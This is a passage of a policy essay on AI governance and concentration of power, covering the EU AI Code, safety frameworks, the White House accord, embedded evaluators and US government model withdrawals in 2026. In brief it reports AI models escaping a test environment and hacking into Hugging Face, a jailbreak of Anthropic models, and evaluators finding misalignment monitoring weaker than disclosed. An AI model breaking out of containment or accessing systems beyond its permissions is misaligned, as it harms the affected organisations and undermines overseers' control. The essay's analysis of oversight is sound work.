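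If the developer keeps the risk, it must write scenarios and run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model. These could show how much the model speeds up research, but not whether the board would stop a chief executive from cutting off a government he disliked. For that, the developer would need what the Code calls model-independent information, which can come from market analyses, forecasts and interviews with experts. It must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though it can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

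The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This concession is sensible because there is no accepted scale for concentration of power, but it means the developer sets the standard for judging its own power. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

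The suggested remedies don't suit this risk well. Samwald and colleagues suggest measures such as filtering the model's outputs, training it to refuse some requests and limiting access to vetted users. Limiting access could make this risk worse, because the developer and a few partners would have a capability that everyone else lacked. The most useful suggestion is probably to give other people tools to protect themselves. The developer could also promise to supply its rivals or give outsiders seats on its board, but it would have to think of those remedies itself.

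Finally, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can have 15 more working days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. In the Model Report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed, disclose whether outsiders, including governments, had any input, and describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. A careful developer might write that its conclusion depends on having two close competitors and an independent board. It would then have to update the report after a merger or a purge of the board.

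A less careful developer could leave those conditions out, and a change of owner would then not clearly require an update. The Code's other examples of reasons to update concern the model's capabilities and uses, incidents, and the quality of the tests. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, and a new owner could take over without changing any of them.

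### The argument over the optional list

The third draft drew the fiercest criticism. CDT objected that a risk now counted only if the model was classed as having systemic risk and the risk itself was specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT thought scale mattered just as much, because so many applications would be built on the same few models. It also argued that some risks to fundamental rights would meet the experts' own criteria. Researchers had found, for example, that larger models could understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it.

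Outside assessors would not have corrected a developer's omissions, because they only had to examine the risks the developer had selected. Civil society groups made the same complaint in a joint letter, which CDT (2025) also published.

Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who led for the European Parliament, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They said they had never intended the assessment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights to be voluntary. They thought the experts had confused the test for whether a model falls under the rules with the risks that its developer must then assess, and they urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if it kept this approach. They also came closer than CDT to the question of who controls a developer, asking what would happen if the companies behind the most influential models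 took up more extreme political positions or helped to manipulate elections.

The experts have the stronger argument on that last point, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by its link to high-impact capabilities. But the politicians were right that Recital 110 specifically mentions democratic processes, and it was odd to leave these to "potential consideration". The final Code partly addresses their objection. A developer must now consider risks to democratic processes when it compiles its list, though it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

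Neither CDT nor the politicians asked the experts to add concentration of power. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did raise concentration in its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, but it worried that the Code's own terms might concentrate the technology further.

The experts responsible for the safety chapter defended a narrow scope in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, and wanted the Commission to say that the duties applied only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also had a practical reason for a narrow scope, having heard that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. This had led them to narrow a forecasting requirement in the third draft.

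That is a fairly strong argument for keeping concentration of power off the mandatory list. An official can compare two models' scores on a hacking test, but two companies' essays about their own power would be much harder to compare, and each company would have an incentive to write a reassuring one. Developers also keep some discretion over risks that are on the mandatory list. The second draft's list included election interference, but MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticized the draft for still giving developers wide latitude to decide whether manipulation had reached the necessary level.

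The argument is weaker as an objection to asking developers for facts. A developer could tell the AI Office who can dismiss its directors, or which public services depend on its model, without estimating any probabilities. The AI Office could check the answers without a new kind of test.

### Market dominance under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, which the experts had suggested as an alternative, deals with market dominance but does not address safety. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose search engines, app stores, operating systems or similar services stand between other businesses and their customers. Once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper, the company must follow fixed rules, such as not ranking its own products above a rival's. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission would first have to show that a dominant company had abused its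 position.

CDT explained that the law covers few companies in their role as AI developers. Some developers are gatekeepers, but their duties concern the services for which the Commission designated them. Google must therefore follow the rules when it builds AI into its search engine. A company that sells only a model has no such duties unless it becomes a gatekeeper, and in March 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was one. Lawyers disagreed on whether the law in its current form could cover general-purpose models at all, so the experts had left some of the risks to a law that might not cover those risks. The law also does little to address institutional control, because a gatekeeper's duties are the same whether its founder or an independent board runs it.

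The Commission has used the law mainly against older kinds of platform. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million over its app store and Meta €200 million over its use of personal data for advertising. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. Gatekeeper rules for cloud services could help AI developers that rent their compute, and would not require anyone to test a model.

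### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. The experts who wrote the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

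The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI had confirmed a serious incident in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 reported.

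In September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

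Concentration of power is much less likely to prompt such questions. Under the Code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If a government gradually became dependent on one developer, that developer would have nothing to report until one of these incidents occurred.

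## Developers' safety frameworks and the White House commitment

The EU's Code at least gives concentration of power as an example of a systemic risk. American developers mostly choose which risks their safety frameworks cover, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no category for the developer's own power.

### What the five frameworks cover

| Developer and framework | Main risk categories | Persuasion or manipulation |
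|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | No category |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Removed in this version |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
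| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | No category |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | No category |

These lists fit the pattern that Bengio and colleagues found across twelve developers.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five with a category for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm. This overlaps with political influence, because a party could use such a model to swing an election. But the category concerns what people do with the model, so Google's lobbyists could win over a senator by ordinary means without it counting towards the threshold.

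Persuasion was one of four risk categories that OpenAI tracked in the 2023 version of its framework. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it would address persuasion through its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Under the new version, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable to be tracked as a category. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

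Concentration of power meets only some of these conditions. It is plausible, and Cotra's scenario would be severe. Power concentrates over years, but the result could become irremediable once nobody was strong enough to reverse it. The main obstacle is measurement, because OpenAI has no test it could run on a model to find out how much power the model gives OpenAI.

Anthropic comes closest to naming power as a risk. One of its thresholds is for AI that could automate research so fast that it endangers international security or rapidly upsets the global balance of power. An evaluator would check this by measuring how much the model speeds up research, so the threshold would be the same whether the benefits went to Anthropic, to the US government or to everyone. (Anthropic also wants its models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, but it set this out in a separate document,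 Claude's constitution.)

### California's definition of a catastrophe

Safety frameworks were voluntary at first. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one and follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

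The law requires a framework to cover "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. A frontier model must also have contributed to it in one of three ways:

1. It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
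3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Most concentration of power does not meet the first part of the definition, because gradual dependence on one developer involves no single incident. The EU's incident reports omit it for the same reason. The second part of the definition excludes much of the rest, because a model that obeys an ambitious chief executive hasn't evaded anyone's control. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If a statute permitted a federal agency to use a model to watch its critics, the definition would not cover that surveillance, whatever its scale.

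Legislators had a fair reason to write the law this way, because a court can count deaths and dollars, and a developer can work out in advance what it has to prevent. But the law also gives developers a reason not to go further, since a company that voluntarily added a chapter on its own power to its safety framework might be fined for breaking a promise its rivals never made.

### Grading the frameworks

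Stelling and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk. In December 2025 they published scores for the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had issued one since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They took their standards from older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and turned them into 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

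The criteria fall into four groups:

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how each leads to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the developer will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
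| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public can see | 20% | 75% |

The "peer ceiling" is the score a developer would get if it matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, equally weighted, and one company scored 80% and 0% on them while another scored 0% and 60%. The companies' averages would be 40% and 30%, but the ceiling would be 70%. For the real frameworks, the overall ceiling was 54%, three times the median of 18%. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

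These scores are low, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young industry. They scored what developers had written, which may differ from what developers do, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. They also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. Several of the frameworks have changed since.

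The risk identification scores are the most relevant to what developers leave out. Frameworks tend to stick to a few predefined categories, and most developers scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat from a commitment. OpenAI did at least explain what it would do about persuasion instead. Concentration of power is mostly left out without any mention, which makes its exclusion harder to assess.

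The findings on governance are more relevant to institutional control. Many developers reserve discretion over drastic steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in any detail. Several developers measured a risk relative to what competitors had already released, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking a promise.

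A reader of most frameworks therefore can't tell who inside the company could stop a release. Stelling and colleagues scored this because it matters for safety, but it is also a basic fact about who holds power in the company. This is probably the part of a framework where safety and concentration of power overlap most, and it is where developers fall furthest short of what their peers have managed.

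### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an agreement about who checks whom. The White House called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Trump published it on his social network as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord covers existing models as well as any superhuman ones.

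Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

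1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
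4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks use a similar structure. The people who take a risk are responsible for controlling it, a second group checks their work, auditors check both groups, and all three report to the board. This would be progress for AI developers, because internal audit and independent oversight were the areas where Stelling and colleagues found the least. A company that put all four layers in place would presumably score much higher on governance.

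None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, concerns competition, ownership or political influence. If a developer kept its most capable model for its own use and lent it to one candidate in an election, the first layer would still show that the model was aligned and had not hacked anyone. The internal team would confirm that the monitoring worked, and the outside auditor would agree. The board committee would receive three accurate, favourable reports.

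The committee is still the most promising layer for anyone worried about concentration of power, because directors can ask about anything they like. Its effectiveness depends largely on who can replace them. If a founder controls most of the votes, members of an independent committee keep their seats only as long as the founder is satisfied with them.

### Self-policing and its critics

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the accord relies on outside auditors. Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. Duball points out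 that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust authority with the Justice Department, but the omission may mean little in a remark to reporters.

The signatories mostly defended the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing they would ever do. Huang denied any conflict between innovation and safety, since the companies would develop technology for both, and said they were "moving together as one". Amodei said that AI had "very real risks" and that the ways to address them were still under discussion. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

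This defence has some practical grounds. Congress has been unable to agree on a federal law, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. The companies could start on internal audits immediately. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, so for now the alternative to a voluntary accord may well have been nothing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

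Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when restraint is against their interests. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told National Public Radio that the harm could be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers, which leads them to take risks that endanger the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

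A report published on the day of the signing helped the critics. The *New York Times* wrote that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before two of the models hacked into Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored those concerns. If that is right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but no one with both the information and the authority to act on it. The accord's second and fourth layers are meant to provide someone with both. But the company's executives would set up those layers, and no official could punish them for doing it badly.

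The courts may provide some enforcement. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a Californian computer-fraud law, and Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". California could also give the accord some indirect force. If a signatory wrote the four layers into the framework it must publish under SB 53, the state could try to fine it for ignoring them. Either route would make the safety promises more credible without adding one about power.

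In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed another set of voluntary pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, which contain ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that promotes relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

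### Evaluators inside the companies

The value of the accord's third layer depends on what the outsiders are allowed to see and what they are allowed to publish. Two of the signatories announced new arrangements in the weeks after the signing.

Anthropic's came first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access much like its own employees have. It compared them to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

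In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Both arrangements go well beyond the usual pre-release test, in which an evaluator such as SecureBio gets access to a model for a couple of weeks. Someone who works inside the company can read internal messages, notice abandoned experiments, and learn about unreleased models. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

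METR has shown that a reviewer invited by a developer can criticise it openly. On 20 October it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

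Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments for a model's safety: that it is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do the harm. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from inability loses force as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about July 2026 is rather weak evidence about 2027.

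The review also shows that redaction can give readers of a public report too favourable an impression. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders know this because METR was free to disclose its view.

### Independence and scope

METR's review suggests that giving evaluators enough freedom would not by itself lead them to assess concentration of power. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence severely, but it was assessing Anthropic's answer to a question that Anthropic had chosen, about one risk in the company's own report. Independence makes an honest answer more likely, but it affects which question is asked only if the evaluator can also choose the question.

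OpenAI and the assessor have to agree on the scope of an assessment. An assessor could ask to examine, for example, who can order changes to a model's behaviour without leaving a record. If OpenAI declined, the assessor would have to decide whether to accept a narrower scope. Most would probably accept, since some access is better than none and another evaluator might take the work if they refused.

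Access could still help with concentration of power in one important case, by revealing whether a developer is breaking Cotra's rule against withholding models better than those it sells. Tests of the models on sale can't verify this, but a METR employee working in Anthropic's offices might know. However, the existence of an unreleased model, and how far ahead it is, are among a developer's most valuable commercial secrets. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could well cover them, and Anthropic's narrower right might too, depending on how the company interprets "narrow".

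There is a reasonable case for not widening the evaluators' scope. METR's staff are good at finding out what models can do and whether they behave as intended, but they have no special expertise in market shares or corporate law. A competition authority has that expertise and can compel a company to hand over documents. Companies might also give evaluators less access if the evaluators were judging how much power the companies' owners should have. And a small non-profit that had inside access to several rival developers and was free to comment on their politics would itself hold a good deal of unaccountable power.

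This seems right for market dominance, where other institutions already have the powers they need. It is less convincing for decisions a developer makes privately about its own models. A competition authority would usually have no reason to ask who can override a safety committee, or whether the chief executive uses a less restricted version of the model than everyone else. An embedded evaluator could find out both without judging whether the company was too powerful. The agreement would only have to include the two questions and a right to publish the answers.

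## Government power to approve or block AI models

Evaluators and board committees can warn a developer about a model, but the developer still decides whether to release it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving the US government the power to overrule that decision. He also wrote at length about how AI could help a government or a company seize power, but he excluded this danger from the tests that would determine whether a model could be released.

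In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei now calls for binding rules on frontier models, like the FAA's rules for aircraft. He compares the models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed. Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have targeted the wrong ones. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, ended that uncertainty, at least for cybersecurity. The model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to an Anthropic summary also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

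### How the government would block a model

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model only for the risks it poses in four areas:

- Cybersecurity, where a model could help attackers break into computer systems.
- Biological weapons, which a model could make easier to develop.
- Loss of control, where a model acts outside its developer's control.
- Automated research, where a model speeds up AI research in ways that make the other three risks worse.

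Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

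A covered developer would test its models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review. A government agency would then read these documents and look for one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
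2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with its safeguards on.

If the agency found a violation, it could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model people were already using.

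The framework is further from aircraft certification than Amodei's comparison suggests. An aircraft design needs a certificate before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas under the framework a developer can sell a model unless the agency finds a violation. The essay calls for mandatory third-party testing of every model above a compute threshold, but the framework only requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly". So the framework describes assurance backed by a power to block, rather than certification in the strict sense. It is still much tougher than the plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

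Amodei wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the framework suggests three kinds. A law could require the agency to sue the developer and persuade a judge, instead of imposing penalties itself. It could allow the agency to act only on the four violations, so an official who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing without a written finding from the developer or an evaluator. It could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, with a fast appeal for any developer that felt singled out. Anthropic presents these as options that legislators can combine, so a law based on the framework might contain only one.

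### Seizures of power

Amodei discusses seizures of power three sections later, under the heading of the state and civil liberties. He fears that AI could give someone enormous power suddenly or in secret, before courts and legislators could respond. A fully automated drone army might carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse. AI could also infer people's private thoughts from data that companies already sell.

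He suggests four remedies for the state:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislators and senior human overseers. A legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and ideally the ban would extend to the police.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies and analysing it for surveillance or law enforcement.
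- Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These remedies mostly restrict what the government may do with a model, so they would apply even to a model that had passed every test in the first part of the essay.

Amodei also worries about companies, but he has less to suggest about them. He gives America's Gilded Age and the East India Company as examples of companies capturing the state or coming to resemble one, and thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. To restrain companies, he points to his testing proposal and says that developers need more internal separation of power than most businesses, citing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the testing proposal would not let the government act against a company for becoming too powerful. If a developer captured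 a regulator while its models kept passing their tests, only its own internal arrangements would restrain it.

### Why stop at four risks?

If Congress added a fifth ground, letting the agency block any model whose release would concentrate too much power, officials could make a plausible case against every leading developer and then choose which to pursue. Better models attract customers, who bring money and influence. A company accused of making a dangerous hacking tool can ask another evaluator to repeat the test, but it would have no comparable way to answer a charge of being too powerful.

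Developers also need to know the rules in advance. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before it asks for permission to sell it. When the grounds for a block are specific, the company can test the model against them during training and fix any problems. But if the grounds include the company's place in the economy, it can't know the answer until an official decides, and a change of administration could reverse the decision.

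The danger is worse because the official would have a stake in the decision. The government buys AI models, and its members care what the models tell voters. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a White House that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers because it controls their access to revenue. Early conditions might be sensible, but later ones could concern what a model may say. For similar reasons, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) should have free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A vague fifth ground would give the executive more of the kind of power that Amodei wants to limit.

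### Why four risks may be too few

Anthropic says it chose its four risks because the harm is severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. By Amodei's own account, a seizure of power meets all three conditions. He says powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy", thinks the repression might be permanent, and expects AI of that kind within a year or two if current trends continue. Anthropic must therefore have left this risk out because nobody can test for it well or because officials would abuse the discretion, not because it matters less.

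Those are good reasons not to block a model on this ground, but weaker reasons not to collect evidence. In Cotra's scenario, one company pulls far ahead because its AI speeds up its own research. Anthropic's framework would require tests for almost exactly that capability, but only because of how it might affect the other three risks. The agency could therefore learn that a developer was about to get far ahead of every rival, but have no power to respond unless the evaluator also found a danger such as biological weapons.

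Amodei gives another argument against a fixed list in a footnote. He says that under rigid requirements in Anthropic's own safety policies, 95% of the compliance effort has tended to go into things that matter very little, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. He adds that a law is much harder to change than a company policy. The framework's list of risks is expected to change over time, but Amodei's own list of dangers has included seizure of power from the start.

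Blocking a release can also concentrate power, because the developer still has the model. The framework requires developers to report on models they use only internally if those are substantially riskier than the ones they sell, but it does not make clear whether the agency could stop the internal use. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, raised the same problem with the government's own testing plan, warning that companies might keep their most capable models to themselves. It urged officials to look at models that were never meant for the public.

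A narrow list is still the better basis for a power to block models, mostly because a broader one depends on trusting whoever runs the executive branch. But this is defensible only if someone else deals with whatever the list leaves out. Congress could pass the testing proposal and ignore the four remedies for state power, which would give the government a new power over developers without any new limits on itself.

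### A voluntary order and a compulsory withdrawal

The government's behaviour in the summer of 2026 was an early test of both arguments. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), whose scope was even narrower than Anthropic's. It required agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

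The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. According to the legal publication Just Security, the government could not lawfully have imposed either by order alone, because it needed authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology and can apply even to foreigners inside the United States. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)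 called the order unprecedented.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable, which essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It said its own teams and outside testers, including the US government, had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had yet found a method that worked broadly. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything.

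The government saw a more serious threat. According to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak of Mythos 5, and the White House worried about China's access to the model. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing Amazon's report.

The two sides negotiated over the following weeks. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and customers began to regain access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). He seems to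 have meant something closer to national loyalty than to technical alignment, and loyalty was not among the risks that Anthropic wanted the government to judge.

### Customer by customer

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to offer the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

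The next day, OpenAI began the limited release. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the flagship version did not reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, but acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model. OpenAI did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, but thought cooperation was the best route to a wider release. Commerce Department staff tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer their questions. The full launch followed on 9 July.

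Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description and said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided when to release their models. The official was probably right about the law. But the government had taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market two weeks before OpenAI's preview, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

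The differences from Anthropic's proposal are mostly procedural:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls | A request | A new statute |
| Ground | National security, apparently a jailbreak | Security testing | Significant risk in one of four areas, or a faulty evaluation |
| Evidence | Verbal, by Anthropic's account | Government tests | Published risk reports and independent reviews |
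| Route to release | Negotiated commitments | More tests and meetings | Correcting the violation, or winning in court |

In both cases the government's concern seems to have been cybersecurity, the first of Amodei's four permitted grounds, so a narrow list of grounds would not have prevented either intervention. Limits on how officials reached their decision would have mattered more. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, the agency would have needed an evaluator's finding and a judge's agreement, so it could not have relied on Amazon's report alone. Amazon would not have qualified as an independent evaluator because it has invested in Anthropic.

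That protection could also delay action against a real danger. If Amazon was right, the model would have stayed on sale to hundreds of millions of people while the agency found an evaluator to confirm the danger. The framework offers temporary measures or a faster lawsuit when a catastrophe is imminent, but someone still has to decide what counts as imminent. Even in cybersecurity, the easiest of the four areas to measure, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether one jailbreak mattered. A Just Security article that favoured mandatory review conceded that tests of whether a model causes harm are still contested and underdeveloped in some fields.

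### A framework nobody can read

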